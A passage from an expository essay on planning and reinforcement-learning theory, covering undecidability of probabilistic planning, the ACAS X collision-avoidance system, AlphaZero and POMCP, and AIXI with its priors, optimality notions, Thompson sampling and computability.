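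Their proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. Mathematicians already knew that no program can always determine whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability. An agent that acts without observing anything faces the same problem as someone choosing a string for the machine, with actions in place of symbols. If a good enough plan exists, a computer that tries longer and longer plans will eventually find it. If none exists, the computer may search forever, because it may never be able to rule out that a longer plan would work.

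An agent with an unlimited computer may therefore still face a planning question that it cannot answer, even in a known environment with a finite number of hidden states. This is consistent with Hutter's claim about finding the best action, because that claim covers only a finite number of steps.

Discounting makes the result matter less in practice. Suppose the reward is at most 1 per step and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Everything after the first 100 steps is then worth at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 0.0003. The agent can ignore those steps, solve the finite problem and know the optimal value to within 0.0003. It still can't always determine whether the exact value exceeds a threshold, because if the two are equal, calculating more steps never rules out a small difference. The later journal version of the proof, Madani, Hanks and Condon's *On the undecidability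 of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), shows that the exact question is undecidable with or without discounting, but extends the result to approximation only for undiscounted rewards.

### What worst cases leave open

A completeness result shows that some instances of a problem are as hard as anything in the class, but not how common those instances are or whether anyone would want to solve them. Suppose the manager has 30 machines that break down independently, each with its own repair budget and its own inspector. The workshop has more than a billion joint states, but what she does with one machine has no effect on the others, so she can solve 30 separate problems with two states each. If a single mechanic has to look after all the machines, she can no longer treat the problems separately, because the mechanic can't repair one machine without leaving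 another.

The theorems don't specify which problems are typical, so they don't establish how hard typical problems are. They also don't show that problems in the easy class are easy in practice. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states is of little use with 10³⁰ states. Littman and colleagues (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, argued that although fully observed processes can be solved efficiently in theory, large ones still needed practical algorithms.

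### A computed policy for avoiding collisions

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X uses a policy computed from a probabilistic model. Its predecessor, TCAS, is carried by large passenger and cargo aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. TCAS extrapolates flight paths in straight lines and applies many handwritten rules. Changing these rules is slow, and one small revision took nearly six years. For ACAS X, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, then used backward recursion to compute the best advice.

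*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a Markov decision process with as many as 10 million states, which represent the positions and velocities of the aircraft. The actions are the possible instructions to the pilots, including no instruction. A near mid-air collision has a large cost, and an alert has a small one. Reversing an earlier instruction or demanding a faster climb or descent has an extra cost. The calculation starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards to find the action with the lowest expected cost in every state. Kochenderfer and his colleagues say there are more possible trajectories than particles in the universe, but the calculation took about 10 minutes on a single thread of a desktop computer. It produced a table of about 300 megabytes, which a computer on the aircraft reads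 once per second.

Some of the computed advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the optimal policy can be to delay the alert, which TCAS does not do. Random movements may soon put one aircraft above the other, making it clearer which should climb.

Several simplifications made the calculation possible. The engineers replaced continuous positions and speeds with a grid and used the fact that the instructions concern only vertical movement. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) split the problem into a part the system controls and a part it doesn't, and combine the two solutions during flight. Without such a split, every further dimension of movement would multiply the size of the table.

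The system departs most from the ideal agent in how it handles hidden information. Aircraft sensors are noisy, so the state is only partly observed, but the engineers computed the table as if it were fully observed. During the flight, the system represents its belief about where the aircraft might be as a set of weighted samples, which it uses to weight the entries in the table. This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty about the present state will disappear after the next action.

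The same assumption would mislead the workshop manager. Suppose she can also wait a day for free, but will learn nothing by waiting. If she assumes that she will know the machine's condition tomorrow, she values waiting at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. She values the inspection at the same amount minus its price, or 7.2, so she waits. The next day she makes the same calculation and waits again. This approximation gives an agent no reason to pay for information that it expects to get for free. It probably does much less harm in the air, where new measurements arrive every second whatever the pilots are told to do.

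In simulated encounters, ACAS X did much better than TCAS. Engineers measure safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the 2012 tests, the ratio was 4.8% for ACAS X and 8.96% for TCAS, a reduction of almost half. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*, Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report ratios of 1.48% for a later version of ACAS X and 3.60% for TCAS, along with 28% fewer disruptive alerts. The TCAS ratio differs greatly between the two papers, so comparing the systems within each test is more informative than looking at either ratio alone.

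ACAS X did worse where the model left something out. In the 2012 tests, it issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways, which Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute to not having modelled such approaches explicitly. Early versions of the logic also assumed that pilots respond to every alert in one predictable way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that departures from this assumption can make the advice less safe, and they extend the method to pilots whose responses vary. The table is optimal for the model's μ, and the engineers had to check separately how well that μ matched real flying.

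The engineers also had to find the right penalties. The first version that Holland and colleagues tested reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. After nine rounds of such adjustments over fifteen months, they had a version they considered acceptable, with about a third as many reversals as TCAS. The informed agent is given its reward from the start, whereas the ACAS X engineers discovered much of what they wanted by looking at what an optimal policy did with the penalties they had first written down.

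A low expected cost doesn't guarantee that the advice is safe in a particular encounter. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore identified geometric configurations in which following the advice is safe under precise assumptions, and formally verified them. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that existing analyses severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, which limits what those analyses guarantee about real flights.

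Since 10 March 2025, a European Union regulation (2025) has allowed large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa, the version of the system designed to replace TCAS, instead of equipment with the existing version 7.1 logic. FlightGlobal describes this as the first major change to the European rules on such equipment since 2015.

### Chess: known rules, unknown opponent

Chess has complete and simple rules, no hidden information and no randomness, but it is too large for the exact method. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) estimated that one move by White and one reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, so there are about 1,000⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ ways for a game to go. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, and merging them leaves roughly 10⁴³ possible positions by Shannon's estimate. The imaginary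 computer that examined a billion billion branches per second would still need about 300 quadrillion years to go through these positions once.

The exact method does work for small parts of the game. Programmers have used backward recursion to build tables that give the outcome under perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, except those where castling is still possible.

Besides computing time, chess differs from the informed agent's problem in what is known about the environment. For White, Black is part of the environment, and the rules specify which replies are legal but not how likely each one is. Exhaustive search usually assumes that Black makes the reply that is worst for White, so the recursion takes a minimum where the informed agent would take an average. The two methods can lead to different moves. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A quiet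 move leads to a draw, while a trap wins unless Black finds the only good reply, in which case White loses. Exhaustive search selects the quiet move. An informed agent who knows that this opponent overlooks the reply 95% of the time sets the trap, because its expected value is 0.95.

Shannon proposed that a machine should look only a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting positions are. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, develops this idea with a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The program builds a search tree in many short passes. In each pass, it follows moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a position outside the tree. It adds this position to the tree and uses the network's estimate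 of its value to update the average value of each move that led there. After the last pass, it plays the move it has explored most. DeepMind trained the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the results of the search and its outcome estimates closer to the actual results of the games.

In a 1,000-game match that Silver and colleagues reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

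Like the exact solution, AlphaZero uses the true rules to work out where each move leads, and it calculates the value of a position from the positions that can follow it. But it does not prove that its move is optimal. It relies on the network's estimates for positions where the search stops, and the error in those estimates has no known limit. The search may also barely explore a winning move if the network assigns it a low probability. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, so it has no model of the particular opponent it will face.

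### Planning by sampling

A similar search can handle partial observations. In 2010, David Silver and Joel Veness published POMCP, a planner that needs only a simulator of the environment, not a table of probabilities. Each pass draws one possible hidden state from the agent's current belief, simulates a course of events from there and uses the total reward to update the averages for the actions it tried. The planner stores the belief as a collection of sampled states. After each real action, it keeps the simulated states that would have produced the observation the agent received. Silver and Veness tested it on a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze, a problem with about 10⁵⁶ states, far too many for any table.

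Sampling works at this scale because the accuracy of an average depends on how much the rewards vary and how many samples there are, not on the number of states. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, then 1,000 simulations of a fixed policy estimate its value with a standard error of at most 0.016. Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one, since the simulations are divided among the branches of the tree, and few reach any particular branch many steps ahead.

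Simulation can also miss rare events. If a disaster happens in one of every 10,000 simulated futures, then 1,000 simulations have about a 90% chance of missing it. This is a serious problem for collision avoidance, where the events that matter most are very unlikely. The backward recursion behind ACAS X includes every trajectory in its model, however improbable, with the correct weight. This is possible only because engineers first reduced the problem to 10 million states.

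POMCP accepts any simulator, but it doesn't produce good plans for every one within a fixed amount of time. If P and PSPACE are different classes, no program can find optimal plans for all partly observed problems in polynomial time, even when the number of steps is limited and every probability is known. The programs that work rely on particular features of their problems, such as instructions that affect only vertical movement, or a board game whose positions a network can learn to evaluate. The theory has practical implementations, including one that aviation regulators have accepted, but none can reliably compute the optimal action in an arbitrary known environment.

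## Unknown environments and the choice of a prior

The engineers behind ACAS X could write down how aircraft move before computing anything. In an unfamiliar environment nobody can supply such a model, and without μ the recursion has no probabilities to use. A Bayesian agent therefore builds a substitute for μ from all the environments it considers possible.

### Turning an unknown environment into a known one

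Suppose one of two bus companies serves the commuter's new town, and she doesn't know which. The good company's buses are on time on 90% of mornings and the bad company's on 30%, whatever happened the day before. She thinks the two are equally likely. Her bicycle still gets her to work on time with probability 0.6.

Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), combines such candidates into a mixture ξ:

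$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here ν is a candidate environment and *w*<sub>ν</sub>(*h*) is the weight the agent gives it after history *h*. The weights before the first step are the prior. After each response, Bayes' rule changes them:

$$w_\nu(hae)=w_\nu(h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}$$

A candidate gains weight if it gave the response a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. On Monday, the mixture gives the bus a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 chance of being on time. If it is late, the weight of the good company falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and the chance that Tuesday's bus is on time falls to 0.375. If it is on time, both rise to 0.75.

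The mixture ξ gives a probability for every response after every history, so it is an environment in the sense used so far. The agent can therefore replace μ with ξ and run the same recursion, which formally reduces the problem of an unknown environment to that of a known one.

As with the workshop manager's inspection, the recursion already includes the value of information, so the agent needs no separate instruction to explore. On Monday the bus and the bicycle each have a 0.6 chance of getting the commuter to work on time. But taking the bus has a value of 0.6 × (1 + 0.75) + 0.4 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.29, while cycling has a value of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, because she learns nothing about the bus by cycling. Genewein and colleagues stress that such an agent explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough.

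The commuter still expects less value than she would if she knew the environment. If someone told her which company ran the buses, she would always take the bus if it was the good company, for a value of 1.8, and otherwise cycle, for a value of 1.2. That averages 1.5, compared with the 1.29 she expects without knowing. Hutter proved that, in general, the optimal value in a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the optimal values in its candidate environments.

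### The universal prior and AIXI

The commuter has only two candidates, but an agent that knows nothing about its environment needs many more. Hutter includes every environment that a computer could simulate, and weights them with a method that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s for predicting sequences. The method requires a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Each program *q* that turns actions into responses receives the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The method keeps every hypothesis that fits the data but gives more weight to simpler ones, in the spirit of Occam's razor. No program is the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights sum to at most one.

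With this prior in place of μ, AIXI's action in step *k* is:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs *q* that would answer the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*m*</sub> with the responses *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>*m*</sub>. The first *k* − 1 actions and responses are the agent's actual history, so any program that contradicts the history drops out. This is Bayes' rule without the rescaling, which Hutter omits because it doesn't affect which action is best.
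- The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step to the last step, *m*.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the recursion from the known case, written out in full.
- The arg max at the front returns the best action itself, not its value.

The rest of the formula depends on the choice of the last step *m* and the reference machine. In his 2003 text, Hutter considered the choice of *m* the only significant arbitrary element and wrote that AIXI depends "slightly" on the machine.

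He shows with an example why *m* cannot be infinite. After √*l* consecutive days of work without reward, an agent can take *l* days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it lives forever, working longer always allows an even longer holiday, so even the informed agent keeps working and never receives any reward.

### Optimal on average and never dominated

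Hutter wrote in 2003 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, and that there were strong arguments for calling it the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. His optimism was reasonable because Solomonoff's method predicts very well. If a program generates a sequence of bits, its number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the reference machine adds at most a constant to that length, because a fixed translation program lets one machine run the other's programs.

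Hutter also showed that no such guarantee is possible for actions. Suppose an agent has a million buttons, and only one gives a reward. About 20 bits specify the right button, but whatever order the agent tries the buttons in, the right one may come last. The number of mistakes can therefore grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to specify the right button. Any claim that AIXI is optimal needs a different definition of "optimal", and researchers have proposed several.

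The simplest kind of optimality is Bayes-optimality, which AIXI has by definition, since no policy has a higher value in the mixture ξ. This requires only that a best policy exists, which is true if the numbers of actions and responses are finite, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. Hutter suggests that this may be enough to regard AIXI as "optimal by construction". He compares it to the standard Bayesian treatment of a gambler who faces slot machines with unknown odds, which many people accept as optimal without further proof. But a Bayes-optimal policy can do badly in the actual environment. In the town with the bad bus company, the commuter's plan has a value of 0.81, while cycling every day would have a value of 1.2.

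A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted average performance would be higher, because every candidate environment has a positive weight. That is impossible, because a Bayes-optimal policy has the highest possible weighted average.

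He also proved a "balanced" version, in which a rival's gains, weighted by the prior, cannot exceed its weighted losses. This still allows a large gain in an environment with little prior weight. A rival that loses 1 in an environment with weight 1/4 could gain up to 256 in one with weight 1/1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival policy dominated a first policy, there would be some first history after which the two choose different actions and the rival gains from the difference. One can then construct an environment that reproduces this history and gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse in this environment, so it cannot dominate the first policy. The environment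 is computable even if the policies are not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

A commuter who stays in bed every morning has a Pareto-optimal policy, because in some computable world staying in bed is the only way to be rewarded. Leike and Hutter note that their environments have only finitely many states, so every policy is Pareto optimal for much smaller classes of environments too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) rejects Pareto optimality as a useful criterion for this reason.

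### Doing as well as the informed agent in the long run

Self-optimisation is a more demanding standard. A policy meets it if, as the agent's lifetime grows, the policy's average reward per step approaches that of the informed agent in every environment of the class. In 2002 Hutter proved that if any policy can do this for a given class, the Bayes-optimal policy does too.

The proof compares policies by their shortfall, which is how much less a policy earns in an environment than the informed agent. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average reward, so its weighted average shortfall is no larger than that of the self-optimising policy. The Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in the true environment is at most its weighted average shortfall divided by the true environment's weight, so a weight of one in a thousand gives a bound of a thousand times the average. But this factor stays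 the same as the agent's lifetime grows, so the shortfall per step still goes to zero.

The theorem applies to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state repeatedly, so that no mistake is permanent. Hutter describes a crude self-optimising policy for them. It acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were right. In a lifetime of a million steps, it would explore for about 10,000 of them, and its shortfall per step would be about 1% times a constant that depends on the environment. If the class of candidates is finite, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the informed agent's average at least as fast.

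With discounted rewards, the agent must also become more patient over time. Hutter requires the ratio of successive discount weights to approach 1, as it does when step *k* has weight 1/*k*². The usual constant discount factor, such as 0.9, does not meet this condition. The agent's horizon then stays equally short as it ages, so the reward lost during a long exploration never becomes negligible.

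The class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policy. In Hutter's example, the agent first chooses between two doors. One leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. The left door leads to heaven in one environment and the right door does in another, so whichever door a policy chooses, it gets no later reward in one of the two. The theorem's condition therefore fails for AIXI's full class, though it holds for many of the smaller classes that engineers study.

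### Acting well from wherever the agent is

An agent in hell cannot undo its first choice. Asymptotic optimality only requires that the agent eventually does as well as possible from its present position. Formally, in every environment of the class, the gap between the optimal value and the value of the agent's policy, both given the agent's own history, must shrink to zero. Hutter thought this a fairer test because choosing the wrong door counts as one mistake, rather than being penalized for all the reward lost afterwards.

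In 2003 he claimed that AIXI passes a version of this test for every relevant problem, although he allowed that the result might not hold in strange environments. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, but not of actions it doesn't take. Its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, but it may miss a better policy that involves a part of the environment it has stopped exploring.

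The test comes in several versions, which differ in what "shrink to zero" means:

| Version | What shrinks to zero | Large mistakes it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap itself, with probability 1 | None after some point |
| In mean | The expected gap | Infinitely many, if they become less and less likely |
| Weak | The average gap over all steps so far | Infinitely many, if they take up a shrinking share of the time |

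In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the discount function is computable. The agent must keep exploring forever, and for long stretches, in case something has changed, and it may lose reward while it explores. They also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, and that for some discount functions no deterministic policy is, computable or not. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presented an agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded, but Inq is not computable.

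None of these guarantees ensures that the agent earns much reward. As *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out, an agent in a trap counts as asymptotically optimal because the optimal policy would do just as poorly from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself in the first step and receives 0 reward from then on, which is asymptotically optimal because no action could improve its situation.

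### A prior that evidence cannot correct

A small example shows how AIXI can fail. At every step, an agent chooses between two arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent knows this. The other arm actually gives 1 every time, but the agent's prior assigns this a probability of only 0.1. The prior assigns the remaining 0.9 to a world in which choosing that arm even once gives zero reward from then on, whatever the agent does afterwards. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

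Staying with the safe arm is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Trying the other arm is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the agent stays. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights at 0.1 and 0.9. The agent faces the same calculation at every later step, so it never tries the other arm, never learns that it was wrong, and gets half of the attainable 10.

The agent is Bayes-optimal, updates correctly, and correctly predicts what the safe arm pays. It fails to explore because it believes that the damage from a bad arm would be permanent. Pessimism alone doesn't explain the result. Suppose the agent still gives the arm a 0.1 probability of being good, but a bad arm would pay 0 for one pull and the agent could then go back to the safe arm. Trying the arm would be worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 5.05, just above the 5 from staying with the safe arm, so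 the agent would try it and find out whether it is good.

Leike and Hutter show that a universal prior can contain the same kind of belief about almost any behaviour. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. They then form a new mixture, which they call a dogmatic prior, that gives this environment most of the weight and ξ the rest. The dogmatic prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment a positive weight.

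Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible value is 1, and the threatening environment gets ten times the weight of ξ. Deviating from the policy is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If following the policy is worth more than 0.1, AIXI follows it, and nothing it observes while doing so is evidence against the threat. With such a prior, AIXI can get stuck on any arm that gives a small reward. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat doesn't affect its choices, and AIXI succeeds at prediction.

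Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime. Its reference machine scrambles the agent's actions with a random key as long as the lifetime. The agent's choices then don't affect its expected rewards, so every policy is optimal. They consider this machine unnatural, partly because even its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime.

Nobody has found a definition of a "natural" reference machine that would rule out bad priors. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a distribution over machines that would favour those that other machines can easily simulate, and found that none exists. Another proposal is to require that the machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short translation programs. Leike and Hutter object that one then has to choose the standard machine. Short translations also may not exclude dogmatic priors.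 By Leike and Hutter's bounds, if the policy only has to be worth more than 0.001, the dogmatic machine can run the original machine's programs with at most 10 extra bits. The bound for running the dogmatic machine's programs on the original machine grows with the complexity of the policy, but a policy as simple as doing nothing adds little to it.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, even if researchers often treat it as irrelevant in the limit. They suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This could help the agent with the two arms if the data included someone else pulling the second arm, but more data from the agent's own experience would not help.

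### Measuring intelligence with the universal prior

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the universal prior to define a measure of intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi$$

*V* is the value of policy π in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program for that environment on the reference machine. An agent scores highly if it earns a lot of reward across many environments, with simple environments counting most. This measure formalizes Legg's informal definition of intelligence.

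The score Υ(π) is the value of π in the universal mixture. AIXI is the policy that maximises this value, so it has the highest possible score by definition. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because heaven and hell are both computable environments and every agent does well in the first and badly in the second. Reversing AIXI's goal gives an agent that minimises reward and has the lowest score.

AIXI has the highest score only if the measure uses the same reference machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter prove three results about what happens when the machine changes:

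- If AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior, its score under the original measure can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.
- If AIXI keeps its original prior, one can choose a measure on which it scores almost 0 while the best policy scores almost 1. The measure gives nearly all its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven.
- For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a measure on which it scores almost as high as any policy can.

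They also point out that, even with a fixed machine, a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing a list of AIXI's actions for the first steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry more than 99% of the weight. If the environment has only two possible responses, the list needs about 18 trillion entries. This policy would score within 0.01 of AIXI even if it repeated the same useless action at every step after the 44th. Such a list exists, but AIXI's definition provides no algorithm for filling it in.

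Despite these results, the measure is still meaningful once someone has fixed a reference machine. It can then be used to compare any two policies, and AIXI scores highest. But the machine is part of the definition of intelligence, and the choice of machine does not follow from any theorem. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that it has no non-trivial optimality result in the class of all computable environments that is independent of the machine. For ergodic Markov decision processes, the Bayes-optimal agent still behaves optimally in the long run if its horizon grows.

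### Thompson sampling and its price

William Thompson proposed a different way of using the posterior in 1933, for choosing between uncertain options, and it avoids the problem of the untouched arm. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended the method to any countable class of environments that contains the true one. Their agent keeps to each draw for one effective horizon, a period long enough to cover most of the discounted weight, and that share grows over time.

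They proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any positive prior. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment never shrinks to zero, so the agent always has a chance of drawing it and acting on it. If another environment predicts different results from those actions, the agent eventually sees the difference and updates the weights. In the end, most of the weight lies on environments whose optimal policies are also nearly optimal in the true one.

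In the two-arm example, each draw gives the agent a one in ten chance of picking the world with the good arm. If it draws once every 22 steps, which cover about 90% of the discounted weight, it pulls the safe arm for 198 steps on average before it tries the other. From then on it earns 1 per step. Its expected value at the start is about 5.55, compared with 5 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

But if the pessimistic prior was right and the arm is deadly, the agent is certain to touch it sooner or later. Its value at the start is about 4.45, while the Bayes-optimal agent again gets 5. After the agent touches the arm, every action is equally bad, so the agent is asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. It even requires the agent to explore all of them, because a trap might contain a hidden treasure.

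They also show that the Thompson-sampling agent can waste a great deal of time in harmless environments. In their example there are *n* + 1 arms. The first gives a reward of 1 − ε, one unknown arm gives 1, and the others give 0. If ε is small enough, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm forever. With *n* = 100 and ε = 0.01, it loses a total reward of 1 over 100 steps compared with always pulling the best arm. The Thompson-sampling agent tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, and so loses about 50. A patient agent might accept that loss, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the search isn't worth it.

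Leike and colleagues also give an example in which the agent never stops making mistakes of the same size. A better path may open after any number of steps, so the agent has to keep checking for it. Each check takes two actions, and after the first the agent always takes the second, even if going back would be better. If the path never opens, the agent makes this mistake infinitely often, although less and less frequently. It is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal.

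A guarantee about total reward requires a further assumption, called recoverability. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy up to some step and then switches to the optimal one. In a recoverable environment, the later it switches, the less its earlier mistakes reduce what it can still earn. This excludes environments like heaven and hell, where an early mistake can be permanent. With recoverability and suitable discounting, the Thompson-sampling agent's average loss per step, compared with the best informed policy, goes to zero. The theorem gives no rate, so this could take a thousand steps or a billion.

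Other agents add deliberate exploration to the Bayes-optimal policy. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp has phases in which it tries to gain as much information as possible, and it achieves weak asymptotic optimality if its horizon grows slowly enough. BayesExp investigates everything, whereas Thompson sampling explores only actions that would be optimal in some possible world. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

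The Bayes-optimal agent may never discover that an action it expects to be harmful is actually safe. The exploring agents would discover this, but they also have to try actions that really are harmful. In the two-armed example, no rule can handle both cases correctly, because nothing the agent observes before trying the second arm shows whether that arm is harmful.

### No free lunch

If so much depends on the prior, a sceptic may ask why an agent should prefer one prior to another. In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved several "no free lunch" theorems for learning and search, showing roughly that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight.

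The commuter's two mornings show why. If the reward each morning is 0 or 1 and can depend in any way on what she has done so far, a deterministic environment specifies six rewards, one for each of her two possible actions on Monday and one for each of the four possible sequences of actions by Tuesday. There are therefore 64 such environments. If all 64 are equally likely, every policy has an expected total reward of 1. A punctual bus on Monday rules out 32 of them, but the bus is on time again on Tuesday in exactly half of the remaining 32, so she has learned nothing about Tuesday.

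The usual reply is that the world is not uniformly random. Buses that were punctual all week are more likely to be punctual today, and an agent that assumes some regularity can exploit this. In 2002 Hutter wrote that admitting all environments leads "at best to negative results". He thought it more useful to assume that the environment has some structure, without assuming which. The universal prior does this by giving much more weight to "the bus is always on time", which needs only a short program, than to a typical irregular pattern of a thousand mornings, which needs about a thousand bits. Infinitely many programs cannot all have equal weight, because the weights could not sum to one.

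This reply answers the objection that all priors are equally good in our world, but it doesn't show that the universal prior is the right one. The agent that avoids the second arm also assumes a structured world, and a dogmatic prior also gives weight to every computable regularity. The reply also requires the true environment to be among the candidates (the "grain of truth" condition). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats this condition as a central difficulty when the environment contains other learning agents. AIXI's prior leaves out any world that contains another AIXI, because such a world is not computable.

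## Computable versions of the universal agent

AIXI weighs every program that could be producing its observations, and no computer can finish doing this. Some of these programs run forever without giving their next response, and no general method can identify them in advance. Hutter therefore described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable". A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, revising its choice of action as results come in. Hutter wrote that the choice eventually settles on AIXI's action, but extremely slowly, and no one can tell whether it has settled yet. For some versions of AIXI, however, no such procedure is certain to settle on the right action.

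### How far AIXI is from computable

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no program computes AIXI's policy, whatever reference machine defines its prior. Suppose some program did. One could then build an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what this program would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. This environment is computable, because it only has to run the program and compare its output with the agent's actions, so it is one of AIXI's candidate environments and has positive weight.

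As long as AIXI follows the program, this candidate predicts every response correctly, so its weight never falls. AIXI also learns to predict its own rewards, so the value it expects from continuing to follow the program approaches zero. Departing from the program is worth at least a millionth of the best possible value. Once AIXI expects less than that from continuing, it departs, so the program does not compute AIXI's policy.

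Some uncomputable functions are further from being computable than others. A function is limit computable if some program gives a series of answers that converges on the right one, even though nobody knows when to stop it. Above that level, a program would need an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, such as whether a given program ever halts. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable, or it would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI faces two obstacles to meeting this requirement.

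The first problem is that two actions can have exactly the same value, and more precise calculation then never rules out a small difference between them. An agent can avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

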